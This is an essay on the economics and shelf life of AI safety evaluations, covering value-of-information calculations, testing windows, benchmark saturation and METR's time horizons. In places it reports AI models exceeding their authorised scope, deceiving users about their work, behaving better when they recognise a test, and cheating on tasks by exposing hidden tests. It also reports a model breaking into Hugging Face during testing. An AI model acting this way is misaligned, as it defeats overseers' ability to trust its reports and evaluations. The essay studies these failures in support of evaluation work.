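In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, including "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the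 Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it also tended not to check back for further directions.

OpenAI had already planned a launch, so its default was to release, and the tests were valuable for their alarms, as in the table's last column. Putting a dollar figure on that value would require the company's own estimates of the losses and of how often its tests flag acceptable models. The tests may not have been the only influence on the decision. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. But Jain attributed the decision to the model's shortcomings, and OpenAI cancelled the launch just before its developer conference, an expensive time to withdraw a flagship product.

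The results were also specific enough to guide repairs. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. Because a developer can fix problems in later versions, as well as release or delay a model, a detailed finding can be worth more than a warning that something is wrong.

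Findings are worth less when nobody can act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of an AI agent it had already deployed, and argues that such an evaluation is valuable only for the repairs that depend on it. Evaluators delivered findings every two weeks, but the company changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company couldn't make repairs as fast as it received findings, though a policy of bundling many changes into a few updates could produce the same pattern. If repairs are the bottleneck, hiring another engineer may be a better use of money than another round of testing.

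### When nobody agrees on the odds or the losses

The worked example uses invented numbers. No developer knows that its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and estimates of the damage from a catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude. The usual response is sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see when the conclusion changes. If the losses stay the same, the 80/10 test is worth buying at $1 million for any prior between about 0.7% and 14%. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 12% can therefore agree to buy it, even though without it the first would release the model and the second would delay it.

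At a 10% prior, the 80/10 test becomes worthless once the loss from a dangerous release exceeds $810 million, because the expected loss from the dangerous models it misses is then too high to justify release even after an all-clear. If the loss were $50 billion, a test with the same false alarm rate would have to miss fewer than about one dangerous model in 300 to be worth anything. When the plausible losses fall on both sides of such a threshold, sensitivity analysis can't settle whether to buy a test.

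Some conclusions hold despite this disagreement. A perfect test is worth $18 million at a 10% prior whether the catastrophe would cost $500 million or $50 billion, because the developer can always delay at an expected cost of $18 million. A developer that would delay by default can therefore calculate the most that testing could be worth without estimating the cost of the catastrophe. This ceiling doesn't apply if the developer would otherwise release the model, because testing can then prevent the whole expected loss from the catastrophe.

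Planners of clinical trials use the same methods, often starting with this ceiling. The trial protocol *A feasibility study incorporating a pilot randomised controlled trial of oral feeding* treats the expected value of perfect information as the most that further research could be worth, and takes a relatively small value as a sign that no more research is needed. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a design in which the calculation is repeated during the trial, which continues only if the next batch of data is worth collecting. A red team could repeat the calculation after each campaign to decide whether to run another.

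Yang, Bestwick and colleagues (2025), in *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, used value-of-information analysis to decide whether a second trial was worthwhile. Many patients' records wrongly list a penicillin allergy, and the first trial compared a programme for testing these patients with usual care. COVID-19 cut recruitment short, and the main analysis covered 811 adults. With a year of healthy life valued at £20,000, the programme's average net benefit over usual care was £806 per patient, but it had only a 48% chance of being cost-effective. The average can be positive when the chance is below half because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. A follow-on trial with 1,267 participants would cost £2.4 million and avoid an estimated £19.6 million in losses from wrong decisions over ten years.

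The second trial's information would be worth £249 per patient if it collected only clinical outcomes, but £3,097 if it also recorded costs and quality of life. The estimates also depended on how the researchers handled the data. When they moved patients who had missed their allergy test into the comparison group, the programme's chance of being cost-effective fell to 20%.

AI evaluators can use the same method, but they have worse inputs. Yang and colleagues had records from hundreds of patients and an accepted price for a year of health. For catastrophic harm from AI, base rates are mostly unmeasured and there is no accepted price. The calculation is more reliable for common problems with measurable costs, such as a coding model deleting data without approval.

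### Who bears the loss

A second objection is about whose losses are counted, even if the arithmetic is right. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but shouldn't have been the one to decide. A company earns money from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors might also use the delay to get ahead.

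To see how far this distorts spending on tests, suppose the developer in the worked example would bear the full $20 million cost of a delay but only a tenth of the $500 million cost of a dangerous release, with the public bearing the rest. The developer's expected loss would then be $5 million from releasing untested and $18 million from delaying, so without a test it would release. The 80/10 test would reduce the developer's expected loss by $2.2 million, so it should pay no more than that for the test. But the test would reduce the combined expected loss of the developer and the public by $38.2 million, from $50 million to $11.8 million. If the developer bore less than 4.5% of the damage, its expected loss would be lower if it released the model even after an alarm, so the test would be worth nothing to it.

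Jackson proposes regulation that would let governments assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A regulator could use the public's losses in the calculation and require tests that a developer wouldn't buy for itself. Making developers pay for more of the damage would also narrow the gap. The public's loss ratio would still be hard to estimate under either remedy. Delay can also hurt the public, for example by holding back a model that would have helped with medical research.

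Kaur suggests that developers publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind each evidence threshold, and register their decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. This would be cheaper and would help under either arrangement. Outsiders could see whether a developer had counted harm to the public and whether any result could have stopped the release.

### Results that change no immediate decision

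Evaluations also serve science and public accountability, which a calculation about one release leaves out. Counting every decision that a result might affect corrects part of this omission. The 60/10 test is worth nothing to the developer deciding on a public release at a 10% prior. But the developer might also have to decide whether to let its own staff use the model. If a mistake there would cost $100 million and a delay would still cost $20 million, then without a test the developer would allow staff use, and the 60/10 test would be worth $4.2 million for that decision. A published result may also help regulators, customers and other developers, and the total should include their savings even though the developer doesn't receive them.

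Scientific benefits are harder to count because nobody knows which later decisions they will affect. A study that improves the next test, or reveals that an existing one doesn't work, may be useful years later. The benefits of accountability are also hard to count. Jackson complains that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it will fix the model safely. Published evidence would let outsiders check, which could make a developer behave better even if no result ever reversed a decision.

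*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) offers a practical rule, though it concerns businesses trying out AI rather than safety evaluations. It doesn't recommend a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless the proposers state an independent reason for running it. For example, a "shadow run" reveals a system's errors but not how much value the system adds. Under the paper's framework, a shadow run has no information value for the decision to expand, but a business can still fund it for what it reveals about risk.

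If the rule were applied to safety evaluations, a funder could pay for a study on scientific or public grounds without pretending that it would decide whether a model is released. People can claim some scientific or public benefit for almost any study, so the rule would do little unless the funder also asked who would use the results and for what.

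## How delay and ageing reduce a result's value

A test result can affect only the decisions that people make after it arrives and while it still describes the models they are deciding about. Turnaround is the calendar time from getting access to a model to having a usable result. Useful life is how long the result, or the test that produced it, continues to inform decisions. A study that takes a year can be worth running if its findings last for five years, but even a test that takes an afternoon can be a waste if a new model arrives the following week and behaves differently.

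A test can remain useful after its earlier results stop applying to new models. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, has a benchmark of requests for help evading the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders. GPT-6 Astra refused every request with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off. An early variant of its successor refused only 2.1%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The earlier result did not predict the next model's behaviour, but the test still detected the change. Other tests become too easy for new models. GPT-5 Pro's score of 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, is still accurate for that model, but the best models now solve nearly every problem, so the test can't distinguish between them.

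### Why results go out of date

The most obvious reason results lose value is that developers replace their models. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. Between the two, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. An evaluator who started on GPT-6 Astra on its release day and took eight weeks would have had 19 days left before OpenAI replaced its flagship. Slower studies have even less time, and developers launched newer models while the laboratory trial of novices in biology was still running.

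Some findings survive the change of model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology exam, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, so anyone relying on the old score would have been about right, even though the refusals had almost vanished. Developers seldom set out to make a model less able, so a finding that a model can do something dangerous will usually hold for its successors. A finding that it can't is much more perishable. (This is only a tendency. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of SecureBio's other biology exams.)

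A result can also go out of date when someone finds a better way to run the same model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an example from ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software, which treats every company's model alike, and close to 100% with a purpose-built adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figure as 99.9%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published scores around the launch, and two Stanford researchers told the magazine that re-running tests under different conditions takes very little time and is good for marketing. Developers have no marketing motive to raise a score for a dangerous ability, so an underestimate there could go uncorrected for longer.

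Other results change because evaluators find errors or disagree about scoring. OpenAI found a misconfiguration and corrected Astra's figures on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

Test content can leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected such results, so it built another version using flaws from the previous three months. That version will age too, once later models train on accounts of those flaws.

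Results based on real use go out of date when users change their habits. OpenAI measured how often its models reasoned about being graded or monitored in replays of its employees' coding tasks. The rate was higher than OpenAI had previously measured for GPT-5.6, which it took as a sign that the conversations had changed. Tests built from replayed conversations therefore need a supply of recent ones.

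### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness makes a test age even if its content never leaks, because a newer model may recognise a scenario that an older one took for real. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about its graders much like evaluations that the model saw in training. Apollo Research compared two OpenAI models at the same reasoning effort and found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 27.7% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 41.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness, according to the system card's summary, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so interprets unchanged alignment scores as a decline.

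Anthropic's models show a similar rise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's system card, which uses the models' internal activity to measure the share of audit transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the models' behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how far to discount the audit.

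A small experiment gives some idea of how much value a result could lose. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them that it was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but it lowered Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. An evaluator whose test was that easy to recognise would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment and one added line, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Findings can also expire quickly. peralice had just published a post saying that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test, and Fable 5.2 made it out of date in four days.

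### How fast tests saturate

FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months before it was saturated. The research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

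The early and late scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's 48 problems and removed 7 others in June 2026. In the extreme case, if no model could have got credit for any of those 19 problems as first written, the highest possible score would have been 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% would mean it had solved 62% of the sound problems. The test may therefore have been closer to the end of its useful life than the raw scores suggested.

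Leakage is a poor explanation for the rise. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and leakage would have produced the opposite pattern. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 remaining problems, so it missed at most one withheld problem.

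One benchmark can't establish a typical lifespan. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used ones. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level anyone has observed. Their index uses the best and fifth-best scores:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

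An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. By the study's cut-off of 0.7, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old.

Saturation is surprisingly weakly related to a benchmark's age, and Akhtar and colleagues report that the relationship is not statistically significant. If benchmarks saturated at a steady rate and 42.9% had done so by 24 months, about 75% should have done so by 60 months. Some benchmarks may saturate quickly while others are designed to last longer. The selection also matters, because the study left out benchmarks without up-to-date results, which would include old tests that everyone had abandoned.

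The count of 29 also depends on how the study handles noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%. If the test is treated as having 20 questions, the index is 0.78 and the test counts as saturated, but if all 400 are counted, the index is 0.007 and the test separates the models well. Switching to the full count changes the ranking of the 60 benchmarks little, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which tests last longest than about how many are saturated. Larger tests last longer, and expert-written ones seem to as well. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

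Cybersecurity tests have lost their value faster than this. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some additional training and human expertise. Slater also calls the alternatives to continuous red teaming useless, but Armadin sells continuous red teaming and has an interest in saying so. OpenAI has less to gain from calling tests outdated, and it has dropped two tests of whether outsiders can hijack a model with planted instructions, because recent models had saturated them.

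A safety test can stop being useful well before it saturates. The best models score about 61% on SecureBio's virology exam, so the exam can still distinguish between them. But the expert baseline is 21.6%, so a developer that adds safeguards to any model that beats the experts can already predict, without running the exam, whether a new model will need them.

### A half-life for value

A simple way to include ageing in the value of a result is to suppose that the value halves every h weeks. After t weeks,

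remaining value = starting value × 2^(−t/h)

Time t starts when the evaluator gets the model, so it equals the turnaround when the result arrives. The value then keeps falling at the same rate. On average, value falls this way if each week brings the same chance that a new model or method makes the result worthless. A half-life of 13 weeks corresponds to a chance of about 5% a week.

| Half-life | Value left after 1 week | After 8 weeks | After 52 weeks |
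|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 84% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 13 weeks | 95% | 65% | 6% |
| 52 weeks | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 104 weeks | 99% | 95% | 71% |

Nobody has measured these half-lives, so 13 weeks is an illustration. It is a reasonable guess for findings about one version of a model, because it is not far from the 75 days between OpenAI's two flagships.

Suppose a result would be worth $6.2 million on the first day, as with the 80/10 test in the earlier example, and informs a series of decisions that the developer can revisit. With a 13-week half-life, it would be worth $4.0 million after eight weeks and about $390,000 after a year. If the test cost $1 million, it would be worth buying only if the result arrived within about 34 weeks. With a two-year half-life, a result that took a year would still be worth $4.4 million.

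The formula is inaccurate when there is a deadline. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a result loses nearly all its value for the decision to publish on the day of publication, however slowly it was ageing before. A four-day delay can then reduce the result's value more than the previous three months did.

Parts of the same study also age at different speeds, so a single half-life can't describe them all. SecureBio's chart of scores on its virology exam still compares models from late 2023 to late 2026 with the same human expert baseline. In an uplift trial, the results of participants who worked without AI should likewise last longer than the results for a particular model. Methods can also remain useful after findings have aged. OpenAI's technique of replaying past conversations was useful again for Astra, although the old findings about other models were not. An evaluator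 who applied a 13-week half-life to everything would spend too little on human baselines and better methods.

Some results go out of date because somebody acted on them, which is no loss. SecureBio reported the missing refusals to OpenAI in its preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, so the original finding no longer described the model.

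### How long testers get before release

Outside evaluators usually get a few days to three weeks for pre-deployment testing. miclchen compiled the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, drawing on system cards and evaluators' reports, with an AI model's help and some spot checks. The table adds two later cases, from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra.

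| Model | Released | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
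| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, which is longer than any period in the table. METR came close with GPT-5, receiving access four weeks (20 weekdays) before release, but its work took three weeks and it is unclear whether access lasted to the end. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days, 15 of them weekdays, and had the updated variants for only the last week.

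In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The published record neither confirms nor refutes this. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and the longest recent periods came in 2025 and 2026. But many developers never disclose how long outsiders had, so the record may leave out the shortest periods. Days of access can also overstate the time for testing. The testers told Axios that they often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. Apollo had high-throughput access to GPT-6 Astra for two of its three days.

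A short testing window sometimes leaves an evaluator with no result. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and a second two days later. It judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

Ageing is a weak reason to hurry an evaluation. If a result's value halves every 13 weeks, a result that takes four weeks keeps 81% of its value and one that takes a week keeps 95%, so the longer evaluation needs to start out worth only about 17% more to match the shorter one. Going from no formal assessment to a real one adds far more value than that. The cost of holding back a finished model gives developers a stronger reason to hurry, but they could reduce that cost by giving evaluators access earlier or by accepting results in stages, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. SecureBio's preliminary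 findings took four days and prompted a repair.

The EU Code also lets an old result stand in for a new one. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable performance on benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, every new model will look comparable. Similar scores can also accompany a large change in safety. GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores were close to its predecessor's, but its refusal rate without the external filters had dropped from 100% to 2%.

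### Testing before the model is finished

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks that testing just before public release comes too late. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote. He may have an interest in this argument, since Apollo would presumably do some of the earlier testing, but the Hugging Face break-in is a strong example in its favour. No test timed for a public release could have prevented it. For harms of this kind, developers need the result by the day they first give the model tools and a task.

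OpenAI has moved some of its testing earlier. Before its staff could use Astra-based models widely as coding agents, the models had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use. Results from tests run even earlier, during training, go out of date very quickly, so those tests need to be cheap to repeat on each new version. A month-long study of a half-trained model would mostly describe a version that no longer exists, but it could still be useful for developing a test to run on the finished model. Having a test ready in advance would have helped Apollo with Opus 4.6.

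Earlier access also requires more from developers, which currently give outsiders access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on [the companies'] good side," and that this dependence leads to short windows and limited access. An evaluator can ask for four weeks, or for a version of the model from the middle of training, but has little leverage if the developer offers three days.

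## Behavioural benchmarks: building, running and replacing them

A benchmark is the easiest kind of evaluation to prepare before a model arrives. Its tasks, scoring rule and human comparison scores have to be paid for in advance, but an outside evaluator with three days of access can then spend that time running the benchmark.

### Building a benchmark

METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio runs on OpenAI's models, cost $0.4 million to build, and that LAB-Bench, a broader benchmark of biology research skills, cost $2.9 million. LAB-Bench's building cost would be $145,000 per model if it were used on 20 models, but $1.45 million per model if it stopped being informative after two. Models have overtaken most biology benchmarks within months, and replacing one of LAB-Bench's size every six months would cost $5.8 million a year.

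Human comparisons take a lot of skilled time. METR has contractors, who average about five years of relevant experience, attempt most of its software tasks. RE-Bench, its set of seven machine-learning research problems, needed 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost at most about $57,000, which is much less than the price of LAB-Bench. Staff time is harder to find than the money. Collecting the human times for RE-Bench and HCAST, a larger set of METR tasks, took several researcher-years, and the result was still incomplete.

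Builders also have to check that the tasks measure what they are supposed to. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original version of a set of airline customer-service tasks.

Some benchmark tasks need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would stop being suitable once it became public. One leading AI company dismissed the concern, telling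 Canal that its model could find new flaws using the open internet. This cheaper approach isn't obviously safe, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during testing only the week before Axios published Canal's account.

### Running it

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, or about $490 for each model on each benchmark. Costs vary very widely around the average, as some of Hugging Face's figures from April 2026 show.

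| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | All the airline customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

These benchmarks measure general ability, but a safety test that gives an agent long tasks has the same kinds of expense. For PaperBench, the model's own work costs about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading by another model adds $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total, and rented processors make up most of the rest. The estimate uses prices for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, so it is only a rough guide to current costs.

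Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better measurement. On a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of them, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A safety evaluator can't assume that an expensive run shows the best the model can do.

Most of these prices are for running each task once. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000, and running PaperBench eight times would cost $76,000 for one agent. Whether the repeats are worth buying depends on the threat. Someone who can try an attack many times needs only one success, so the 60% figure may understate the danger. Repeats are more useful for assessing a plan that allows only one attempt at each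 of many steps, because it depends on consistency.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. This helps evaluators less than one might expect, because they mostly need to test the newest models, which do better the more an evaluator spends on running them. Cottier puts the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

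### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known benchmark result for AI agents, and it shows how the money and time are spent. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

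Before there is a model to test, contractors attempt the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents will have, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality checks. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish sooner.

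When METR receives a model, it sets up access and then spends some time on elicitation, using a small development set of tasks. Staff choose the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and feeds it the results of its actions) and fix problems that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. They then measure the model on a separate, larger set of tasks, because they might otherwise tune the scaffold to the tasks that determine the score.

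The model then attempts each task in six independent runs, about 1,000 runs in all, with a limit on time and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). An earlier METR analysis describes eight runs per task as typical. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and people flag others. Several reviewers check the flagged runs and settle the final scores. They also check that the model had enough tokens to show what it could do. The process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because broken infrastructure and faulty tasks often force restarts.

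Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR's model of success can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws new samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and fits the curve again.

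The curve averages over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, 14 weeks after the enlargement, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours.

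Five tasks at six runs each make only 30 runs. The other 1,000 or so runs don't make up for that small number, because almost always succeeding on four-minute tasks is hardly any evidence of a model's chances on a 20-hour task. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve and on a handful of tasks near the top of the range.

METR showed how fragile its horizon estimates had become with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. When METR counted the model as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though this assumed better performance than the model had achieved. Failures on easy tasks flatten the success curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, which has only five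 tasks in the suite. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

The suite no longer gave a usable horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depends on how it counts these runs.

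| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these ways of scoring cheating runs is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the run as a failure can understate its ability. Marking it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

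It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The horizon therefore contributed little to the decision it was meant to inform. The cheating, however, was direct evidence of how the model behaves when a task is hard and a shortcut is available.

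### The trend is sturdier than the numbers

Human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

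A different correction goes the other way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. Successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts failed, and including the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That doubling time could also be wrong if stronger contractors tended to take on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

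Even when the human time for a task is correct, it is an uneven measure of how hard the task is for AI. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

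An uncertainty of a factor of two or more is a serious weakness when a release decision depends on whether one model has passed a threshold. The trend is still useful for planning when the next suite has to be ready.

### The replacement

METR published a successor to the old task suite on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

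If that rate continues, a suite whose longest tasks are four times a model's current horizon will last about seven more months. Each further doubling of task length adds 3.6 months but doubles the human time each baseline attempt takes. Moving from 16-hour tasks to 32-hour ones adds two working days to an attempt, while moving from 160 hours to 320 adds four working weeks. METR can't keep extending the suite this way for long unless it finds a way to judge task difficulty that takes less human time.

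The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks leave plenty of room for future models to improve, so they may stay informative for longer. But if experts have to read every answer, METR must repeat for each new model work that it used to do only once, when it built a task.

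### Choosing fewer questions

Evaluators can often get nearly the same results with much less computing. The largest savings come from leaving out questions that don't help tell models apart. HELM, a suite of language-model benchmarks that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. A later study found that HELM would have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 0.5% to 1% of the computing.

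Item response theory helps to choose the questions. It uses earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. tinyBenchmarks used this method to reduce a general-knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's full score to within about 2%.

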